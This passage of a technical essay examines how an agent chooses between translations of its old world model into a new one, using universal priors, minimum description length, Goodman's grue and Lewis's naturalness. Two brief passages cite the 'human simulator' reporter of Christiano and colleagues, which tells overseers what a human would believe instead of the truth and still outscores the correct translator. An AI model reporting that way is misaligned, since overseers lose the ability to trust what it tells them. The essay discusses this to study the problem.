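Another kind of knowledge comes from earlier changes of theory. When chemists discovered isotopes, they kept calling all atoms with six protons carbon, whatever their number of neutrons. When mineralogists found that jade was two different minerals, people kept the name for both. Suppose we collect ten such cases and find that people kept the broader meaning in eight of them. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to 2 bits, so a map that counts carbon-14 as carbon would start with a 2-bit advantage. Someone who collected ten other cases might find that people kept the broader meaning in only six, which would give an advantage of about 0.6 bits.

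Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to add background knowledge to a universal prior. One can put it before the data, as if it were earlier observations, or give it to the machine as extra input. The second method suits maps well. If y is a chemistry textbook, the relevant length is K_U(φ | O₀, O₁, y), and a program can find the definition of carbon in y instead of stating it. But the textbook doesn't necessarily shorten the interpreters, so two machines that both have it can still rank two maps differently.

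More basically, a machine ranks far more maps than anyone knows anything about. Someone with no information about the ring should give all eight rotations the same length. The machine with three extra bits for the rotation, the counterpart of the indifference prior, does this, but it doesn't break the tie. An ordinary programming language probably would, but the result would reflect its designers' habits rather than any knowledge of the ring.

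Designing a whole machine is also an awkward way to express a small piece of knowledge. The 2 bits for carbon-14 could be a separate term in the score, where other people can see them and object. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) makes a related point about learning algorithms. Arguments for a preferred universal machine look very much like arguments for particular assumptions about the data, so he recommends examining those assumptions directly.

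### Convergence with more data

Another response, from Rathmanner and Hutter, is that the choice of machine affects predictions only for short sequences. They suggest putting all of scientific knowledge in front of the data, so that every sequence is long.

The priors of any two machines differ by at most a constant factor. Suppose a predictor loses −log₂ p bits when it gave probability p to the bit that comes next, and programs for machine V need c extra bits to run on machine U. Then the predictor using U's prior loses at most c bits more than the one using V's over the whole sequence. With c = 617, the difference averages at most about 0.0006 bits per prediction over a million predictions.

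If a computable process generates the data, both predictors also converge to the correct probabilities, except on a set of sequences with probability zero. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

### Neth's dilemma

No program can compute a universal prior, so a real agent has to use a computable approximation. The philosopher Sven Neth pointed out that this undermines the appeal to convergence. Sterkenburg explains the problem using an argument that Hilary Putnam originally made against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction.

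For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it never learns. A program can generate this sequence by computing the predictor's probability for each possible next bit and choosing one with probability at most ½. The predictor's log loss is then at least one bit at every step, while a predictor with the sequence's program built in has zero loss.

For example, if the predictor always gives both bits a probability of ½, the procedure can choose 0 every time. After a million zeros, this predictor still gives the next zero a probability of ½, while any sensible alternative gives it a probability close to 1. Every computable predictor fails in this way on some sequence. Two approximations can fail on different sequences, and then their predictions may never agree.

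Neth concludes that defenders of universal priors can't give both of their usual answers. If they use approximations to answer the objection that these priors can't be computed, they can't use convergence to answer the objection that the priors depend on the choice of machine. If they insist on convergence, they have to keep a prior that nobody can use. One could require all acceptable approximations to agree in the long run, but the approximations would then have to share assumptions beyond computability.

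Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate a universal prior excludes almost nothing, because any computable prediction method counts as a finite approximation to the prior defined by some universal machine. Similarly, someone who prefers a particular map can choose a machine on which even a brief search for short programs finds that map first.

Even if we could compute universal priors, their convergence would not be enough to choose a map, because it concerns only predictions. On the ring without a landmark, an agent that uses φ₀ and an agent that uses φ₃ make the same predictions from the first step but go to different cells. Prefixing the data with a library of scientific knowledge helps only if something in the library is relevant to the choice of rotation.

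### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Someone might accept that the choice of machine is arbitrary and still argue that the theory supports simplicity in general. On this argument, universal predictors prefer sequences with short descriptions and are provably reliable, so preferring simplicity leads to the truth.

Sterkenburg replies that this conclusion only restates an assumption. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved that a predictor that prefers short descriptions is a Bayesian predictor that gives positive weight to every effective hypothesis. Any Bayesian predictor with a countable list of hypotheses is reliable if the true one is on the list. The conclusion is therefore that a predictor that assumes an effective source will succeed if the source is effective.

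This proof doesn't require simple hypotheses to have larger weights. We could give a weight of ½ to a very complex hypothesis and only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the hypothesis that the sequence is all zeros. If the sequence is all zeros, the predictor still loses at most 100 bits in total and converges to the right answer.

Sterkenburg's 2017 paper further weakens the connection with short programs. The usual definition gives short programs more weight because a fair coin produces a given short program more often than a given long one. A coin that lands on 1 in 90 percent of tosses produces the program 11111 with probability 0.59 and the program 0 with probability 0.1, so the five-bit program has more weight than the one-bit program. Sterkenburg proved that both coins give the same set of priors across all universal machines. The preference for short programs is therefore a feature of one way of writing these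 priors, not of the priors themselves.

He doesn't claim that simplicity is useless, and he says that his argument has no direct bearing on practical methods such as minimum description length. For maps, his argument removes one possible justification for preferring simpler ones. The map that treats carbon as lead in a distant galaxy still seems wrong, but a theorem about reliable prediction can't justify rejecting it, because that map may predict everything the agent ever sees.

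### Words that fit the world

Philosophers have faced the same problem with ordinary words. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman defined an object as grue if it is green and has been examined before a certain time, or if it is blue and has not. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. To English speakers, "All emeralds are grue" seems more complicated than "All emeralds are green", because the definition of grue mentions a time. But green would seem more complicated to people whose language had the words "grue" and "bleen" instead, where bleen is grue with the colors exchanged, because they would have to define green as grue if examined before that time and bleen otherwise.

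We can do the same with a map that exchanges carbon and lead in one distant galaxy and is otherwise normal. Let "larbon" mean nuclei with six protons outside that galaxy and 82 protons inside it, and let "cead" mean the reverse. In a language with these two words as basic terms, the odd map has a short description because it sends larbon to carbon and cead to lead, while the description of the normal map has to mention the galaxy.

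David Lewis answered in 1983 and 1984 that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words people use. Perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, mark real similarities between things and appear in the laws of nature. The longer another property's definition in terms of these, the less natural it is. On this view, green is more natural than grue, and having six protons is more natural than being larbon.

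Lewis gave a strong argument that simplicity needs a privileged vocabulary. For any theory, however complicated, we can define a predicate F that applies to everything in the worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in any other world. The theory can then be stated as "everything is F". If any predicate is allowed as a basic term, every theory can be made this short. In the same way, building a favorite map into a reference machine gives that map a short description.

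Lewis also used naturalness to decide what words refer to, a problem very close to choosing a map. Putnam had argued that if a theory is consistent, we can reinterpret its words in many ways that all make it true. Lewis replied that the correct interpretation must fit what people say and assign their words properties that are as natural as possible. An agent following Lewis would measure the length of maps in a language whose basic terms are the perfectly natural properties, as far as its new world model has identified them.

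Such a language would exclude larbon but not the near-ties in the greenhouse or on the ring, because air temperature is about as natural as soil temperature, and no cell is more natural than another. It also wouldn't settle how to encode the logical parts of a program, because mass and charge have no bearing on whether the lambda calculus or combinatory logic has the better basic operations. Theodore Sider has extended Lewis's idea to logical vocabulary, but applying it here would still require showing that one set of combinators is more natural than another.

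### Evidence from neural networks

One could also look for a preferred measure of simplicity by examining which methods succeed in practice. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 paper by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who chose the parameters of a neural network at random and recorded which function the network computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function followed 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is its complexity as measured by a standard compression method. The distribution of the random parameters made little difference. Since neural networks do well on real data, this could be evidence that the world tends to be simple in this particular sense.

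Sterkenburg agrees that the result is interesting, but he doesn't think it helps to treat K̃ as a stand-in for a universal measure. K̃ describes one particular bias, and it is more useful to ask which kinds of data that bias suits. Maps raise a further problem. Researchers can check a network's predictions on millions of examples, but to check whether a measure of simplicity picks the right maps, they would need many cases where they already know the right map, including some where rival maps make the same predictions.

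### When the simplest interpretation is absurd

J. R. G. Williams argued in "Eligibility and Inscrutability" (2007) that Lewis's rule can choose an absurd interpretation even if we know which properties are perfectly natural. His argument uses a well-known result in logic. If a theory is consistent and a program can list its axioms, some interpretation makes the theory both true and entirely about the natural numbers. Every predicate of the theory, such as "is a cat", then stands for some property of numbers that we can define in arithmetic.

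The more complicated physics is, the longer the ordinary definition of "cat" gets, because we have to define cats in terms of particles, or whatever lies beneath particles. The definitions in terms of numbers stay the same length, so they are shorter if physics is complicated enough. By Lewis's rule, people would then be talking about numbers whenever they seem to be talking about cats.

The human simulator of Christiano and colleagues likewise has a shorter description than the correct translator once the predictor is large enough, and a better reference machine can't change that either.

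Maps between world models can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent on the ring starts in cell 0 and has a new, very detailed model of its own wheels, in which one step in a hundred fails because a wheel slips. The model also includes a counter of attempted steps. One map computes the agent's position from the positions of millions of particles and sends the state to the corresponding old cell. Another map divides the counter by eight and uses the remainder as the cell number.

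The counter map is much shorter. It also fits the old model better, because steps never fail in the old model and the counter never misses a step. The sensor reading is constant, so no observation counts against the counter map. An agent that used this map would stop when its counter reached a multiple of eight, even if a slipping wheel had left the agent in the wrong cell.

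## When a difference in bits is decisive

Even without a single correct reference machine, the gap in description length between two maps can be large enough to settle the choice on every machine that anyone is willing to use. No published work appears to specify how large the gap must be, but known results about codes and programs suggest five tests. A decisive gap should be larger than the number of bits that switching machines can add, remain when the maps are coded differently, hold between the shortest possible descriptions and not only the shortest known ones, be too large to arise by chance, and be large enough for what is at stake.

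### Other machines and other codes

Suppose someone measures the gap on machine U and would also accept several other machines. If, for each of those machines, the gap is larger than a + b, the total length of the two interpreters, then all the machines rank the two maps in the same order. Published interpreter lengths are good enough for this test, even though nobody knows the shortest interpreters, because a shorter interpreter would only lower a + b.

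A gap that fails the test may still have the same sign on every machine in the list, because a + b is only the worst case. Adding a machine to the list can raise the required gap but cannot lower it.

The a + b bound doesn't cover simpler codes, such as a numbered list of rotations, so one has to recompute the gap under each code that seems reasonable. This is usually easy, but it guarantees nothing about codes one hasn't tried. Counting parameters, for example, can hide a real difference. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes an experiment with two two-parameter formulas for how bright a light of a given intensity looks. The experimenters generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula, but Stevens's formula fitted the points better in 67 percent of the trials, because it can match more patterns. Normalised maximum likelihood corrects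 for this by adding more bits to Stevens's formula. Two classes of maps could likewise tie under a parameter count and differ under a better code.

Recoding the observations affects the comparison less than recoding the maps. Adriaans and Vitányi (2009) prove in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* that if a computable rule f renames all strings of a given length one for one, the curve of the best two-part length against model complexity shifts by at most K(f) bits, plus a constant. By the same argument, the gap between two particular models changes by at most about twice that amount. The result doesn't hold if one replaces each record with its shortest program, because perfect compression removes every pattern and a trivial model fits as well as any other.

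### Shortest known and shortest possible descriptions

Description lengths on a universal machine are hard to measure because no program can compute K_U(x) for every x. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. A slightly longer program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. This would take about 40 more bits to state the number one million and perhaps a few hundred for the search. A program of less than 11,000 bits would therefore print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. Grünwald and Vitányi discuss a similar paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can describe in fewer than twenty words" describes that number in twelve words.

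One can still approximate K_U(x) from above by running all programs shorter than x for t steps and taking the length of the shortest one that has printed x (*Kolmogorov complexity in perspective*, 2008). As t increases, this estimate falls and eventually reaches K_U(x), but there is no way to know when. According to *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020), for any running time and any size of error, the estimate is too high by more than that error for infinitely many strings.

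To show that a map φ is shorter than a map ψ by at least g bits, one must exhibit a short program for φ and prove that every program for ψ is at least g bits longer. The first step is easy, but a theorem by Gregory Chaitin limits what can be proved in the second. If T is a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic, that proves only true statements, then there is a number L such that T can't prove K_U(x) > L for any string x.

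The proof uses a program that lists the theorems of T until it finds one of the form "K_U(x) > L", and then prints x. Suppose that the rules of T take 5,000 bits and the rest of the program, including the number L, takes 500. If the search succeeded for an L of 5,500 or more, a 5,500-bit program would print a string whose complexity T had proved to be greater than L. The theorem would be false, so the search can't succeed. T therefore can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above 5,500 bits, even though almost all long strings do.

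*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) notes that Chaitin also treated a theory's complexity as a measure of its power, and that Michiel van Lambalgen, Don Fallis and Panu Raatikainen criticized such interpretations of his result. The limit on proofs about maps doesn't depend on that interpretation.

There are two partial exceptions. The first is a table for ψ produced by coin tosses. Its complexity is almost certainly close to its length, but serious rivals to a good map don't come from coin tosses. The second is a very short map, because one can check every shorter program. This worked for the greenhouse maps, which had only a few shorter terms to check. For a 30-bit map there are about a billion shorter programs, and some may run for a very long time without any sign of whether they will stop.

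In practice, people use a restricted code instead. In *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length* (2000), Grünwald recommends codes for which one can always compute the shortest description, even though they miss some regularities. Such a code removes the uncertainty about lengths that comes with a universal machine, but the a + b bound no longer applies. Either way, a measured gap between the lengths of two maps always depends on which codes or programs were used.

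For finite models, one can calculate the data's part of the gap, log₂ [p_φ(D) / p_ψ(D)], directly from the old model's probabilities, and it's the same on every machine.

### Shorter descriptions that fit worse

Nobody can tell when a search for short descriptions has finished, so an agent has to stop at some point and use the shortest description it has found. That description may give a worse model than a longer one found earlier. Adriaans and Vitányi describe a method that runs all programs up to a certain length in parallel and keeps the model with the shortest two-part code found so far. The method can change its choice only finitely many times, and its final choice fits about as well as any model within the length limit. But there is no test for whether a choice is final, and a change before the final one can make the fit much worse.

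They show this with finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. An automaton serves as a model of the strings it accepts. The data in their example are the 256 ten-bit strings that start with 0 and contain an even number of 1s. One automaton stores each of these strings separately as a path in a tree. It accepts exactly the strings in the data, but its description takes more than 10,000 bits. Another has only two states and checks whether the number of 1s is even, so it accepts 512 ten-bit strings. Describing it takes about 17 bits, and specifying which 256 of the 512 strings are in the data takes about 507.

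The two-state automaton shortens the description by over 9,000 bits, yet it misses the fact that every observed string starts with 0. The tree didn't miss this; its description was just very wasteful. An automaton with four states accepts the same ten-bit strings as the tree and takes about 35 bits, so a longer search would return to the better model. (The paper's other example can't work as printed, because it gives one part of a string a complexity greater than its length.)

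Adriaans and Vitányi also prove that a switch is safe if the new two-part code is shorter than the old one by more than the number of wasted bits in the old model's program, plus a logarithmic margin. In the automaton example, the formula for the margin gives about 100 bits. The number of wasted bits is the program's length minus its model's Kolmogorov complexity, so in general nobody can compute it.

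The same thing can happen with maps. In the corridor with about a million new cells, an agent might first find the correct map as a table of 20 million bits, and then find a 30-bit program that sends every new cell to the same old cell. If this useless map makes the data 5 million bits longer, its total description is still about 15 million bits shorter. The correct map gives the shorter total once the agent finds a program of a few hundred bits that computes it by halving the cell number.

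### Could the gap be chance?

If the data contribute k bits to the gap in favor of φ, the observations were 2ᵏ times as probable under φ as under ψ. Equal odds before seeing the data then become odds of 2ᵏ to 1 in favor of φ. Such a gap can arise by chance even when φ is wrong, but a large one is rare. If the data follow one model, the probability that a rival code describes them in at least k fewer bits is at most 2⁻ᵏ, a result Grünwald calls the no-hypercompression inequality.

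To prove it, let p(D) be the probability of the record D under the true model, and let L(D) be its length in the rival code. If the rival wins by at least k bits, then L(D) ≤ −log₂ p(D) − k, which is the same as

p(D) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ · 2^(−L(D)).

The total probability of all the records on which the rival wins by that much is at most 2⁻ᵏ times the sum of 2^(−L(D)) over those records. By Kraft's inequality, that sum is at most 1.

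The result holds for records of any length and for any rival code. Bloem and de Rooij (2018), in *A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis*, explain it by counting codewords. Suppose all 2³⁰ records of 30 bits are equally likely. To save 20 bits on a record, a code must give it a 10-bit codeword, and there are only 2¹⁰ of those, so the code can save that much on only about one record in a million. They add that one must choose the rival code before seeing the data. Afterward, anyone can design a code that gives the actual record a one-bit codeword.

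If an agent compares 1,000 rivals with the true model, the probability that at least one beats it by 20 bits is at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.001. For a larger class of maps, the agent doesn't need to count the rivals if it uses two-part lengths, because each rival's total already includes the bits needed to specify it. By the same proof, if φ is correct, the probability that at least one rival has a two-part length k bits below −log₂ p_φ(D) is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Bloem and de Rooij use this argument to search a network for as many patterns as they like without a further correction.

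However, the total for φ includes the description of φ itself. Suppose that φ is correct and takes 12 bits to describe, and that a rival's two-part length is 20 bits shorter than φ's. The rival's length is then only 8 bits below −log₂ p_φ(D), an event with probability at most 1 in 256. If φ took more than 20 bits, the inequality would give no useful bound, because a correct map can lose simply by having a long description.

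The same limit holds if the agent watches the gap grow and stops as soon as it looks convincing. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) explain in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that this follows from Ville's inequality. For two maps, we can prove it by considering all the records that end when ψ first gets k bits ahead. None of these records is the beginning of another, so their probabilities under ψ add up to at most 1. Each is at least 2ᵏ times less probable under φ, so their probabilities under φ add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ. On the ring with a landmark, the probability that the data ever put φ₃ 20 bits ahead of the correct map is therefore less than one in a million, even if the agent walks forever.

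This requires a rival whose predictions don't depend on how long the record will be, which rules out normalised maximum likelihood. For a record of two seeds, it gives "neither sprouts" a probability of 0.4. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) shows that if the record will contain three seeds, the same first two results have a probability of 0.397. An agent that recalculated this code after every seed would be using a different rival each time.

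The inequality can also fail if the true model belongs to a family with an unknown parameter, such as the chance that a hybrid seed sprouts, and the agent uses a standard code for the whole family. Bloem and de Rooij remedy this by comparing the rival with the family's best fit to the data. If the rival beats the best fit by 20 bits, it beats every member of the family by at least 20 bits.

Even a large gap is only evidence against the losing model. *Safe Testing* (2019) describes testing whether a string came from fair coin tosses by compressing it with a program such as zip. If zip saves 30 bits, coin tosses would have produced such a string with probability at most one in a billion. But this doesn't mean the string came from whatever source zip compresses best. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) similarly concludes that evidence against one hypothesis supports a particular alternative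 only in special cases. On the ring with a landmark, the drifting gap between maps φ₃ and φ₅ will eventually put one of them 20 bits ahead of the other, though both are wrong.

None of this applies to prediction-equivalent maps, because the gap between them would be the same whatever the agent had observed. For example, a 20-bit gap between φ₀ and φ₃ on the ring without a landmark doesn't depend on the data, so it can be neither a coincidence in the data nor evidence from it.

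### What is at stake

The gap in bits that the agent needs depends on what happens if it picks the wrong map. In ordinary carbon, only about one atom in a trillion is carbon-14. A map that counts carbon-14 as carbon and a map that doesn't will therefore assign nearly the same utility to any diamond made from ordinary carbon. The agent can choose between these maps on a one-bit gap, or even at random.

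The choice matters much more when the translated utilities are opposed. Suppose the agent can open a valve. This is worth 1 according to φ and −M according to ψ, and leaving the valve shut is worth 0 according to both. If φ is ahead by G bits and the agent treats this as odds of 2ᴳ to 1, opening the valve has a positive expected value only if

G > log₂ M.

This is a special case of a rule from Polson and colleagues, in which how strong the evidence must be depends on the prior odds and the ratio of the two possible losses. If the harm is as large as the benefit, any gap in favor of φ is enough. If the harm is a thousand times as large, the agent needs a gap of 10 bits, and if it is a billion times as large, a gap of 30 bits.

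The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the stakes, M, so uncertainty about the machine usually matters more. If switching to another acceptable machine could reduce the gap G by up to c bits, a cautious agent should open the valve only if G > c + log₂ M. With c = 400 and M = 10⁹, the agent needs a gap of about 430 bits, only 30 of which come from the stakes.

A difference in length between two maps may also not represent odds at all. A Bayesian can treat it as prior odds. But *Minimum Description Length Revisited* explains that in the minimum description length approach, one can give a simple model a short codeword without believing the model is true, in the hope that it will already predict well from a little data. This is a sensible reason to start with simple models, but it doesn't justify betting on one of two maps that make the same predictions.

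### Three gaps

Suppose φ is ahead of ψ by 5 bits, and two acceptable machines each need a 200-bit interpreter for the other. On the second machine, φ could be up to 405 bits ahead or 395 behind. A slightly longer search for programs could also remove most or all of the gap, since even Tromp's self-interpreter later became 4 bits shorter. And if all 5 bits come from the data, a wrong map can lead the correct one by this much with probability up to 1 in 32. A 5-bit gap is therefore enough only when very little depends on the choice.

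With the same interpreters, a gap of 1,000 bits is still at least 600 bits on the second machine. If the gap comes from the data, it is far too large to be chance and large enough for any realistic stakes. If it comes from the lengths of the maps, it is less secure. Suppose the best known programs take 300 bits for φ and 1,300 for ψ. If better methods halved the program for ψ, roughly as they did with one of Tromp's interpreters, it would take 650 bits and the gap would fall to 350, less than the 400 bits by which switching machines might shift it.

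A gap that grows with the data eventually exceeds any fixed requirement. On the ring with a landmark, the correct map gains about 0.63 bits per step on each of its rivals, so from a tie, its lead should reach 430 bits after about 680 steps. But steady growth shows only that one map predicts the record better than the other. In the two-reporter example, 1 percent of the training answers are wrong. After a million answers, the human simulator would be about 70,000 bits ahead of the direct translator, even though it is the wrong reporter.

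### What to do when the gap is too small

There appears to be no published work on what an agent should do when the gap between two maps isn't decisive. The examples suggest that if the maps make different predictions, the agent can look for the observations that separate them fastest. On the ring with a landmark, an agent that stands still in 0′ gains about 2.54 bits per step instead of 0.63, so it would need only about 170 steps to reach 430 bits.

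If the maps are prediction-equivalent, the agent needs evidence that its world models don't contain, and people may have it. The question has to use the terms of the new model. For example, the agent could ask the owner of the greenhouse whether they mean the temperature of the air or the soil, since asking only what temperature they want won't help. If a person answers such a question correctly 90 percent of the time and both answers are equally likely beforehand, each answer provides 3.17 bits of evidence. Ten independent answers that agree would provide about 32 bits, enough to justify risking a harm a billion times as large as the benefit if the maps are otherwise tied. Ten answers from people who share a misunderstanding would provide much less. Sometimes people may not have considered the question before, as with carbon-14, so they would be making a decision rather than reporting something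 they already knew.

The agent can also choose actions that are good under every map still in contention. It can make its diamonds from carbon-12, and it can keep both the air and the soil at 20 degrees. On the ring without a landmark, it can keep walking, which gives it a utility of 1 on one step in eight whichever rotation is right. Staying in one cell has the same expected utility, but would probably yield nothing.

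Caution can also prevent the agent from learning. In the windowless workshop, a cautious agent would never go outside and hear the birds, so it should first ask someone who has seen the yard.
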